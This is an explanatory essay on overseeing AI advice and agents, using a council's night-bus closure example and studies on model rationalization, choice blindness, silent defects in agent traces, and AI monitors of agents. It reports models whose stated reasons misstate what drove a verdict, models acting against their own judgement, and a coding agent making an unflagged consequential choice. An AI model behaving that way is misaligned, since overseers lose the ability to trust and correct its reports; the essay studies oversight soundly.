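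Kasat and colleagues call this "moral ventriloquism", and suggest that training rewards the language of mature reasoning without ensuring the reasoning itself. They concede that their evidence can't prove this. The top of Kohlberg's scale closely resembles what developers train models to say, so high scores may reflect only that resemblance. The LLM judges had similar training and may have scored the answers too generously. Scoring at the same stage on every dilemma is also not necessarily a fault, since a person who applied principles carefully to all six would score just as uniformly.

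Their other main result is closer to the third test. For most models, the reasoning and the chosen action broadly matched, but some models combined high-stage arguments with actions that fitted a lower stage. The gap was largest in GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B, and smallest in the largest models trained to reason. This suggests a mismatch, but the result depends on assigning a stage to an action. Someone might refuse to steal the drug from fear of prison or from respect for other people's rights, and the refusal would look the same.

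*Principled Under Pressure* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) avoids that problem by using the model's own judgement as the standard. The study put 248 scenarios to each model twice, in separate conversations. In one, the model was an agent under pressure and had to choose an action. In the other, it had to judge which action was right. Two of the open models tested, OLMo-3 and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, acted against their own judgement. Three others showed no gap that the study could detect. Whether a model was consistent depended on how developers had trained it after the initial stage. Both inconsistent models acted more in line with their stated judgement when they reasoned about the stakes first. Consistency helps people only if the model's judgement is good, and a system that consistently applied a bad limit on bus subsidies would still pass the test.

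The reasons a model gives also depend on when it gives them. *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2025) used 640 dilemmas in which a self-driving car can save only one of two groups. Reasoning written before the decision relied more on duties and fairness, while explanations written after it relied more on outcomes, such as the number of lives saved. The later explanations may be rationalizations, but committing to a verdict early can also change how a model reaches it, so each set of reasons might be accurate for its own condition. Only an experiment that changes the stated reasons could show which is true. Either way, an officer who asks why the system recommended closure should not expect a later explanation to match the reasoning that came before the verdict.

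### Readers and the appeal of an argument

People are poor at working out from a model's text what influenced what. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (2025), 80 participants each answered 50 multiple-choice questions about which parts of a model's reasoning had influenced later parts. They were right 29 percent of the time, just above chance, and none reached 50 percent. Technical education, frequent use of AI and extended deliberation made no difference. The officer's task is harder than theirs, because the cause they were looking for was in the text, while the budget note does not appear in the memo.

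Readers may also like the argument. In *The Moral Turing Test* (Garcia, Qian and Palminteri, 2024), 230 people judged short justifications written by humans and by GPT-3.5 models, which are now very old. In dilemmas that required personally harming someone, participants agreed more with the models' justifications than with the humans'. They agreed less when they believed a machine had written the text, whether or not it had. Suspicion of AI might make an officer reject more memos, but it would not help the officer tell a real reason from a rationalization.

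People may not even need the argument. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, asked Americans whether it is right to push the man in the footbridge version of the trolley problem. Participants first read advice for or against pushing him. Some saw ChatGPT's full argument and others only its recommendation, and the researchers told some that the advice came from "a moral advisor". The analysis covers the 1,269 participants who correctly remembered the advice and its source.

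| Source and form of advice | Called pushing right after advice to push | Called pushing right after advice against |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, with argument | 70% | 27% |
| ChatGPT, without argument | 77% | 23% |
| Moral advisor, with argument | 75% | 18% |
| Moral advisor, without argument | 78% | 19% |

Adding an argument to the advice did not significantly change people's verdicts, although they rated advice with an argument as more plausible. Krügel and colleagues suggest that people find a dilemma uncomfortable and welcome any way out. Those who followed the advice also rated the same text as more plausible when they thought it came from ChatGPT, even though they gave ChatGPT less moral authority. The researchers interpret this as rationalization, in which participants who could not point to the adviser's authority credited its argument instead. Alternatively, people may have expected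 less of a chatbot in 2023 and been pleasantly surprised.

The experiment used one dilemma and advice that ChatGPT wrote in December 2022. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* found that recommendations without reasons swayed people less, so arguments probably matter in some cases. But if a bare recommendation can move people this much, an officer may accept the night bus closure before considering whether fairness supports it.

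### People who justify choices they did not make

In experiments on choice blindness, researchers secretly swap a person's choice for the alternative and see whether the person notices. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tried this with 50 people doing the kind of work companies use to train chatbots. Each person chose the better AI response in 20 pairs. After some choices, Wu showed the selected response alone on a new page and asked the person to justify choosing it. Four times per person, Wu instead showed the rejected response, under a heading that identified it as the one the person had selected.

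Participants failed to report 91 percent of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 reported none of theirs. One participant had chosen an answer explaining that the name "morning star" refers to Venus, but when shown the other answer, which confusedly described Lucifer as a planet, praised it as "specific and accurate". Justifications for unnoticed swaps were as long as those for answers participants had actually chosen, and took about as much time to write.

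The figure measures only objections, so some participants may have noticed more than they reported. A swap counted as detected only if the participant wrote that the displayed response was not the one they had chosen. Criticising its quality did not count. Some justifications drew on the response the participant had actually selected, and 40 percent of participants showed some sign of awareness during or after the task. But an officer who feels that something is wrong with a memo and approves it anyway protects the council no more than one who notices nothing.

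People did better when their own moral views were reversed. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) asked 160 people in a Swedish park to rate their agreement with 12 moral statements on a clipboard. A hidden strip of paper then reversed two of the statements, so that someone who had agreed with forbidding mass surveillance of email now appeared to have agreed with permitting it. The researchers asked participants to read the statements aloud and explain their ratings. Participants corrected 44 percent of the reversals of abstract principles and 50 percent of those about current issues. Still, 69 percent missed at least one reversal, and 53 percent argued unequivocally for the opposite of their stated view at least once.

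Hall and colleagues found a higher detection rate than Wu partly because they also counted people who said afterwards that something had felt wrong. But people noticed 34 percent of the reversals for principles and 49 percent for issues at the time, still far more than Wu's 9 percent. Prior opinions are a likely explanation. Wu's participants compared unfamiliar texts, often with little at stake between them, while Hall's discussed surveillance, prostitution and war. In Hall's Swedish study, people with stronger views also noticed more reversals, though they still missed 31 percent when they had chosen an extreme end of the scale.

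This suggests that the officer should write down a provisional verdict and the main reason for it before opening the memo. An officer who has noted that the night riders have no other way home can then compare the memo with that reason. Nobody has tested whether this helps reviewers of AI advice, and it would reveal a disagreement with the memo more readily than it would reveal that the memo gives a false account of what caused its verdict.

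These experiments show that people do not monitor reasons closely, but none measures how often people detect rationalization by an AI. Participants in the choice blindness studies were explaining what they took to be their own choices and had not been asked to look for errors. People may examine a machine's reasons more critically than their own. A direct study would need systems whose real reasons the researchers already knew. It would also have to let reviewers change the request and run it again, because they cannot tell a real reason from a rationalization when the two texts are identical.

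Asking the system to explain itself later is a poor substitute. Wu also told 15 models, calmly and falsely, that they had preferred the response they had rejected. Nine of them almost always corrected the mistake when their earlier reasoning was still in the conversation. When only their choice remained, four models became significantly more likely to accept the false claim, and DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5 to 51.7 percent. If an officer misremembers a recommendation and asks the system to justify it, the system might give a good defence of advice it never gave.

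### When the real cause matters

Reasons that come after a decision can still be good reasons. Cushman defends rationalization as a "useful fiction". An infant who crawls to a high edge and pulls back acts on instinct, without any belief about heights. If the infant then concludes that heights are dangerous, that belief doesn't explain why it pulled back, but it is true and useful later. Instincts, habits and social norms often contain information that nobody has put into words, and in Cushman's view rationalization makes it available for reasoning.

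*Hard domains, biased rationalizations, and unanswered empirical questions* (2020) argues that rationalization's usefulness depends on the domain and that it is unlikely to help in many important ones. Morality may be one of them. In a commentary on Cushman's article, the philosopher Jake Quilty-Dunn cites an experiment in which people who had just eaten beef jerky were less inclined to believe that cows have emotions than people who had eaten cashews. Eating beef provides no information about cows' minds, but doubting that cows have emotions makes the eater more comfortable. Dahl and Waltzer object instead that rationalization is rare and occurs mainly when people choose between nearly equal options. If they are right, a reviewer should most expect it in close cases like the night bus.

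Cushman's defence also depends on the habits being adaptive, as natural selection and experience tend to make them in people. A model's habits come from its training, which may have rewarded answers that please readers or save money. Those habits could still reflect moral knowledge from the human-written text the model learned from, but the officer can't assume they do.

For a single decision, the quality of the argument matters more than its origin. If the council did apply a £5 limit last year and the limit was a good one, then fairness is a reason to close the night route, regardless of why the system mentioned it. The councillors can adopt the argument as their own, but they need to check it against the objections, because a system that produces arguments for a verdict it has already reached may leave out whatever counts against it.

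The real cause of a verdict matters when the same system will decide the next case. Suppose the council next asks about a hospital bus that costs £4 a journey. Councillors who believed the first memo will expect the £5 limit to protect this route. A system that follows the budget will recommend closing it if the council still needs savings, and may give emissions from half-empty buses as the reason. Ellis and Schwitzgebel describe how frustrating it is to argue with people who rationalize, because they replace each refuted reason with another and the real basis is never discussed. The councillors could spend a whole meeting refuting the point about emissions without learning that the recommendation depended on the budget.

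An officer who has one memo and won't use the system again can therefore spend the available time on the argument. If the council plans to use the system for every route in town, the officer should run the four versions of the request before the councillors accept the first recommendation.

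## Moral errors inside long reports and agent runs

Suppose the council goes on to use the system for every route in town. The system now works as an agent, which means it carries out a long task by itself with tools such as a web browser and a spreadsheet. It downloads the ticket data, cleans it, estimates who would gain and lose from each closure, and writes a 60-page report. The job takes 200 steps and leaves an agent trace, which is a record of the agent's steps, tool calls and explanations. The officer has one morning to check the report and the trace.

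A short memo states its morally important claims within a few lines of the verdict, but in a long run the agent may make the choice that decides what happens to the night bus long before it writes anything about fairness. Nobody seems to have planted moral errors in long runs and counted how many the reviewers found. The existing research uses software, web searches and pictures, so applying it to moral errors is an inference.

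### A moral choice in a routine step

In step 14, the agent drops every journey that has no recorded exit stop, because it can't calculate a travel time without one. Analysts routinely do this. But 15 of the 150 night riders are hospital cleaners with paper passes, which record only where a passenger gets on. The step removes all 15, and every later calculation is correct for the riders who remain. Across the town, the step removes less than 2 percent of journeys, so an officer who sees that figure in the trace will probably read on.

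*What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of step, dropping incomplete records, as an example. Dropping them may be reasonable, but it can change which population an analysis represents, so a person should get the chance to decide.

They also ran a test in which a choice of this sort was hidden in a technical setting. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had to pick the best setting for a classifier, a program that sorts cases into groups. The plan named two measures of success but didn't rank them. With one setting, the classifier sorted 70 percent of cases correctly and found every case it was meant to find. With the other, it sorted 80 percent correctly but found only a third of the cases it was meant to find. Codex chose the second and explained its assumption only in the final report. If the classifier had been looking for residents who need help getting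 home from hospital, that choice would have left out two thirds of them.

When Sun and colleagues added a review procedure, Codex asked the user to decide. The user also preferred overall accuracy, so the outcome was the same.

### Steps that each look defensible

An agent can also leave people out a few at a time over a long run. Suppose the council has decided that a minute lost at night counts 1.5 times as much as a minute gained by day. The 150 night riders' losses then count as 15,750 minutes, more than the 12,000 that daytime riders would gain, so the agent should recommend keeping the route.

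But the agent drops incomplete records, then ignores people who rode fewer than four times last month, then counts each group ticket as one rider. All three choices have sensible explanations, and they barely affect the daytime riders, most of whom commute alone with a season card. Each choice, however, removes about a tenth of the remaining night riders.

| Steps taken | Night riders left | Weighted loss in minutes | Better option |
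|---|---|---|---|
| None | 150 | 15,750 | Keep the route |
| One | 135 | 14,175 | Keep the route |
| Two | 121 | 12,705 | Keep the route |
| Three | 109 | 11,445 | Close the route |

An officer who asks whether each of the three steps would change the recommendation by itself will answer no every time. Starting from the finished analysis and undoing one step at a time works better, because undoing any of the three brings the number of night riders back to about 121 and changes the recommendation.

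Even this test would fail if there were a fourth step of the same size. Only 98 night riders would remain, and undoing a single step would no longer save the route. The officer would have to compare the final number of riders with the number in the raw data.

### How much a spot check catches

If the officer can't read all 200 steps, they could spot-check a random 10 percent. If the error is in a single step and the officer recognises it a third of the time on reading it, the spot check has about a 3 percent chance of catching it. The physicians who checked AI-drafted messages corrected about a third of the flawed ones.

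chance of catching the error = share of steps read × chance of recognising it = 0.10 × 0.33 ≈ 0.03

The officer would miss the error about 97 percent of the time. Reading everything would raise the chance of catching it to at most a third, since few people can read 200 steps as attentively as 20.

Choosing the steps well is far more efficient. If the agent removes or merges data in only 20 of the 200 steps, an officer who reads exactly those 20 has a one in three chance of catching an error like the one in step 14, with the same effort as the random check.

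Spreading an error over several steps gives the officer more chances to come across it, but steps that look defensible are harder to recognise as wrong. If three steps were each as easy to recognise as the single-step error, the random check would catch at least one of them about 10 percent of the time. If the officer sees the problem in only one in 20 of the steps they check, the chance falls to about 1.5 percent.

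Some people affected by the decision may not appear in any step. If the hospital's night cleaners resign because they can't get home, patients will wait longer for a clean bed, but patients don't appear in the ticket data. An officer could read all 200 steps carefully and find no sentence to object to. The officer is likely to think of the patients only if prompted by something outside the trace, such as a separate stakeholder list.

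### What a summary removes

Many reviewers will read only the summary. A one-page summary of a 60-page report has to leave out almost everything, and data cleaning is among the first things a sensible writer would cut. The writer might then claim in the summary that the analysis covers every bus journey in March, even though page 41 lists journeys that were excluded. Reviewers who read only the summary would have no reason to doubt this false claim.

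The loss can build up when each document is based on the one before. In an invented case, the agent's notes mention the paper passes, and the full report, the summary and the councillors' briefing each have a 70 percent chance of keeping that mention if the previous document included it. The mention reaches the councillors only about 34 percent of the time (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7), even though no writer was especially careless.

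### How a reasonable process won people's trust

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies by Microsoft researchers in which people checked an agent's work. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company. The agent, Magentic-UI, browses the web for its user and shows a running account of its steps beside screenshots.

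In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once. Participants working with the agent got one of nine attempts wrong when ordering a pizza, five of ten when collecting recipes, and ten of twelve when working out what a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. In six of the aquarium runs, the agent could not find the price for a child and estimated it. Three participants noticed the estimate, but none of them got the right answer. Another participant saw that the agent was not using the official website and decided to trust it anyway.

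The second study gave participants finished runs and one of three new displays. Participants identified 39 percent of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's process, 52 percent with a written explanation linked to evidence, and 65 percent with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each display came with its own tasks, so the tasks may account for part of the difference.

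The participants' comments suggest another cause. Those who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the agent's steps seemed logical, or that they would have taken a similar approach. They were usually right about the plan, but the error was in how the agent carried out one step. The bus agent's plan is also sensible. Any analyst would download the data, clean it, estimate the gains and losses, and compare them. A flowchart of the plan would show step 14 as part of a box marked "clean the data".

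For the third study, the researchers built a display around the list of requirements and assumptions, with links to the relevant steps and screenshots. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with the old display and four with the new one. Half of the answers were wrong.

| Measure | Old display | New display | Hedges' g |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers judged correctly | 73% | 77% | 0.18 |
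| Time taken when identifying a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 |

Hedges' g is the difference between two averages as a multiple of how much individual results typically vary. Participants identified wrong answers 41 seconds faster with the new display, and their times typically varied by about 62 seconds. Dividing 41 by 62 gives about 0.67, which a correction for small samples reduces to 0.65. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

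With so few participants, all three effects are uncertain. The plausible range for time saved includes no saving, the range for confidence starts just above zero, and the range for accuracy runs from a moderate decline to a large improvement.

The averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with the old display and 13 of 24 with the new one, a miss rate of 46 percent both times. The small gain in overall accuracy came entirely from sound answers, of which participants wrongly rejected two with the old display and none with the new.

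So the new display made people faster, and more confident when they missed an error, but it didn't help them catch more errors. One reason may be that a green tick appeared beside each requirement the agent marked as met, even when the agent was wrong. Participants also tended to check parts with clear right answers, such as arithmetic, and missed errors elsewhere. An officer who confirms the agent's total by multiplying 109 riders by 70 minutes has done the same. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues point out that participants could repeat the task in a browser, which may have made the difference between the two displays smaller than it would be in daily use.

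### Defects that set off no alarm

Most moral errors in a long agent run probably don't trigger an error message. The program stops with an error if the agent's spreadsheet refers to a column that doesn't exist, but it runs normally if the column exists and leaves out the hospital cleaners.

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) compared silent and visible defects in an experiment with 36 people, who each used a coding agent for six short programming tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In another two, it had a defect that made an automatic check fail, with a comment that exposed the problem. In the remaining two, it had a defect that the check did not detect. The instructions warned that the check covered only basic functions.

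Participants readily noticed the visible failures, since they could not move on until the check passed. They fixed only 28 of the 71 silent defects, or 39 percent. In 79 percent of the misses, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

In 65 of the 71 cases, the reviewers did more than run the compulsory check on the code. But they often reran the example they had been given or asked the agent to check its own work, which was unlikely to reveal anything. In 35 cases they produced evidence that exposed the defect, but in five of these they did not realise what it meant.

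A useful check uses a case that the suspected error would affect. In one task, code that was supposed to add up a member's charges ignored refunds. A test with a cancelled charge gives the right total despite the defect, but a test with a charge and an equal refund exposes it, because the total should be zero. For the bus report, the equivalent is to follow one hospital cleaner with a paper pass, rather than a daytime commuter, through the analysis and see whether she is still included at the end.

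Participants fixed from 8 percent of silent defects on one task to 75 percent on another, so the 39 percent figure is not a general rate. They fixed 28 percent in the first three tasks and 51 percent in the last three, after they had seen how their earlier solutions performed. They did not check more often in the later tasks, but they aimed their checks better and understood the results better.

Skill seems to have mattered too. Beginners fixed 17 percent of the silent defects and advanced programmers fixed 57 percent, though the groups had only six and seven people. A council officer who knows bus policy well may still be a beginner at data cleaning.

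### Rare errors, and errors after the first one

Participants in that experiment saw defective code in two out of three tasks. If only one report in a hundred leaves out an important group, the officer may do worse, because people often miss things that rarely appear. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked people to look for tools in pictures crowded with other objects. The searchers missed 7 percent of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30 percent when one picture in a hundred did. People who rarely find anything may give up sooner, or want stronger evidence before they report something.

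Sawyer and Hancock (2018) tested this effect on emails in *Hacking the Human* and found that people sorting them detected a smaller share of the malicious ones when these were rarer. However, emails are short, and a malicious one contains something to recognise. Nobody seems to have tested the effect on people looking for omissions in long reports.

Dissanayake and colleagues found a weak hint that a recent error keeps people alert. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from six people. Overall, participants fixed about the same share of silent defects before a visible failure (39 percent) as after one (40 percent).

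Finding one error can also make people miss another in the same material. Radiologists call this "satisfaction of search". In a 1990 experiment, Berbaum and colleagues added artificial nodules to chest X-rays, and radiologists then missed more of the real abnormalities. Later studies found that people often keep looking after the first find, despite the name, so that find may distract them or use up some of their attention.

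Research on this effect has mostly used images, and tests on prose seem scarce, but the effect could easily occur in prose too. An officer who finds a wrong fare on page 3 already has an error to report, and may read page 41 less critically as a result.

### Using another model to watch the agent

A language model can read all 200 steps in minutes, so the officer could ask one to point out the choices that need a decision. Sun and colleagues built the AgentMonBench benchmark to measure how well models do this in software projects. It has three parts with 100 examples each.

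In the first part, the researchers removed a few requirements from a project's instructions, and the model had to find rules that the code follows but that are no longer in the instructions. In the second, they changed the code's behavior in five ways that none of the existing tests catch. The third uses real conversations between people and coding agents. The model is given each conversation up to the point where the user objected, and has to identify the decision that the agent should have asked the user about.

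Eight models took the test twice, once with the raw material and once with a version that grouped related evidence and linked it to its sources. Two LLM judges scored the answers from 0 to 1.

| What the model had to identify | Raw material, worst and best model | Organised evidence, worst and best model |
|---|---|---|
| Unstated requirements | 0.12 and 0.49 | 0.22 and 0.56 |
| Silent changes of meaning | 0.13 and 0.69 | 0.16 and 0.73 |
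| Choices a user would want to confirm | 0.26 and 0.51 | 0.28 and 0.52 |

The last row is closest to moral review because the model has to judge which of many decisions matters to a person. In the other two parts, it can compare the code with written instructions. Organising the evidence also improved the best and worst scores less in this part than in the other two.

Those scores come from conversations that all contained a decision worth raising, and the models were told this. A separate test gave three models a mix of conversations with and without such a decision. Using the raw material, GPT-5.6 Luna flagged 90 percent of the conversations with one and 88 percent of those without, so its warnings were almost useless for telling them apart. Using organised evidence, another model, GLM-5.3, flagged 54 percent of those with one and 16 percent of those without. Its warnings were much more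 useful, but it still missed nearly half of the conversations that contained such a decision.

Length seems to make the task harder for models too. On average, three models pointed to a decisive passage in 67 percent of the shortest third of the conversations and 42 percent of the longest third. The long conversations may also have been harder in other ways.

In every failure the researchers examined in the conversations, the decisive passage was in the model's input. The three models had the evidence but did not identify the decision it described as the one to raise. The researchers had switched off the models' reasoning features or set them low for the test, so the same models might do better with more reasoning, and newer ones probably would.

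### What oversight looks like in practice

Software developers have more experience checking agents than almost anyone else. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in the summer of 2025 for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. Twelve worked for the same large company, and nearly all used agents several times a week.

The developers did much of their oversight before the agent started. They set limits, such as a list of files that the agent must never delete, drafted plans with the agent, and split the work into small pieces. They rarely watched an agent while it worked, and did most of their checking afterwards. Some checked thoroughly. One read and approved every line of code that would become part of a larger system, because colleagues would rely on knowing exactly how it worked.

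Many took shortcuts, and four were common enough for Dhanorkar and colleagues to describe them:

- treating the agent's plan as an accurate account of what it did
- taking passed tests as proof that the code was correct
- skimming the output and the agent's explanations for anything odd
- trusting the agent when the subject was unfamiliar

Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these as necessary adaptations, since nobody can read everything. They may work well for ordinary bugs, but a reviewer using all four would still miss the error in the bus run. The agent followed its plan, no test failed, and removing less than 2 percent of journeys doesn't look odd. An officer who has never cleaned a dataset would also be most inclined to trust the agent at the cleaning step.

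Corrections give reviewers more to read. Developers said they had to review the code again after each fix because the agent might have changed something else. If the officer tells the agent to put the paper passes back, the agent may rerun the analysis and make new choices in steps the officer has already checked.

These developers mostly gave their agents small tasks, which made it easier to work without live monitoring. Agents now do much longer tasks, so the habits Dhanorkar and colleagues recorded may offer less protection than they did in 2025.

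### Whether better-organised evidence is enough

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the problem goes deeper than poor displays, because overseeing agents weakens the abilities that oversight requires. An agent produces more material than its user can follow and keeps asking for approval, so the user starts to approve without much thought. Users who no longer do the work themselves also gradually lose the skill to judge it. If developers train agents on users' approvals, tired users will reward confident, easily skimmed output, which makes later errors harder to notice.

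Mitchell and colleagues partly agree that reviewers need better tools. But they argue that an explanation helps only a reader who has the attention and knowledge to question it, and that it can increase trust in a wrong answer. A display also cannot cure fatigue or supply missing expertise. They want organisations to give reviewers breaks and regular practice without AI, and to choose reviewers who gain nothing from approving the work.

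The third Microsoft study supports their point about displays, because better-organised evidence didn't change the miss rate and made people more confident in their mistakes. The AgentMonBench results favour better organisation, but only models took that test, so the results don't show that a human reviewer would catch more errors.

The claim that overseeing agents weakens people's ability to check them has less direct support. Mitchell and colleagues wrote a position paper that draws largely on evidence from older forms of automation, studies of chatbots and users' own reports. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, people's experience with agents was unrelated to how many silent defects they fixed, whereas experienced users should have fixed fewer if using agents had weakened their checking. This is only weak evidence against the claim, because the experiment had just 36 participants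 and the heavier users may have been better programmers to begin with. Participants' improvement in the second half of the session suggests that feedback can quickly sharpen people's checking, though nobody knows how long the benefit lasts.

Mitchell and colleagues propose a measure that would give officers such feedback. The council could plant known errors in some reports and tell officers afterwards which ones they missed. Officers would see errors more often, which might counteract the effect of rarity, and the council would learn its own miss rate. The planted errors would have to include omissions, or officers would get better only at finding wrong numbers.

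Organised evidence probably helps with moral errors only if it addresses a moral question, rather than describing the agent's process more neatly. A list of assumptions does this in part, because an officer can doubt a claim like "Riders without a recorded exit stop don't affect the result" but not a step like "cleaned the data". List-then-check review is similar, since the reviewer has to give a verdict on each item.

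The council could also require a head count. Before the run, the officer would instruct the agent to record, after every step that removes or merges data, how many people remain on each route and who was dropped. Clinical trial reports already do this for patients, with a diagram showing how many left the study at each stage and why. For the night bus, the record would show 150, 135, 121, 109. The officer could read it within a minute and ask who the missing 41 people were. The count would still leave out the hospital's patients, because it starts with the ticket data, which never included them.
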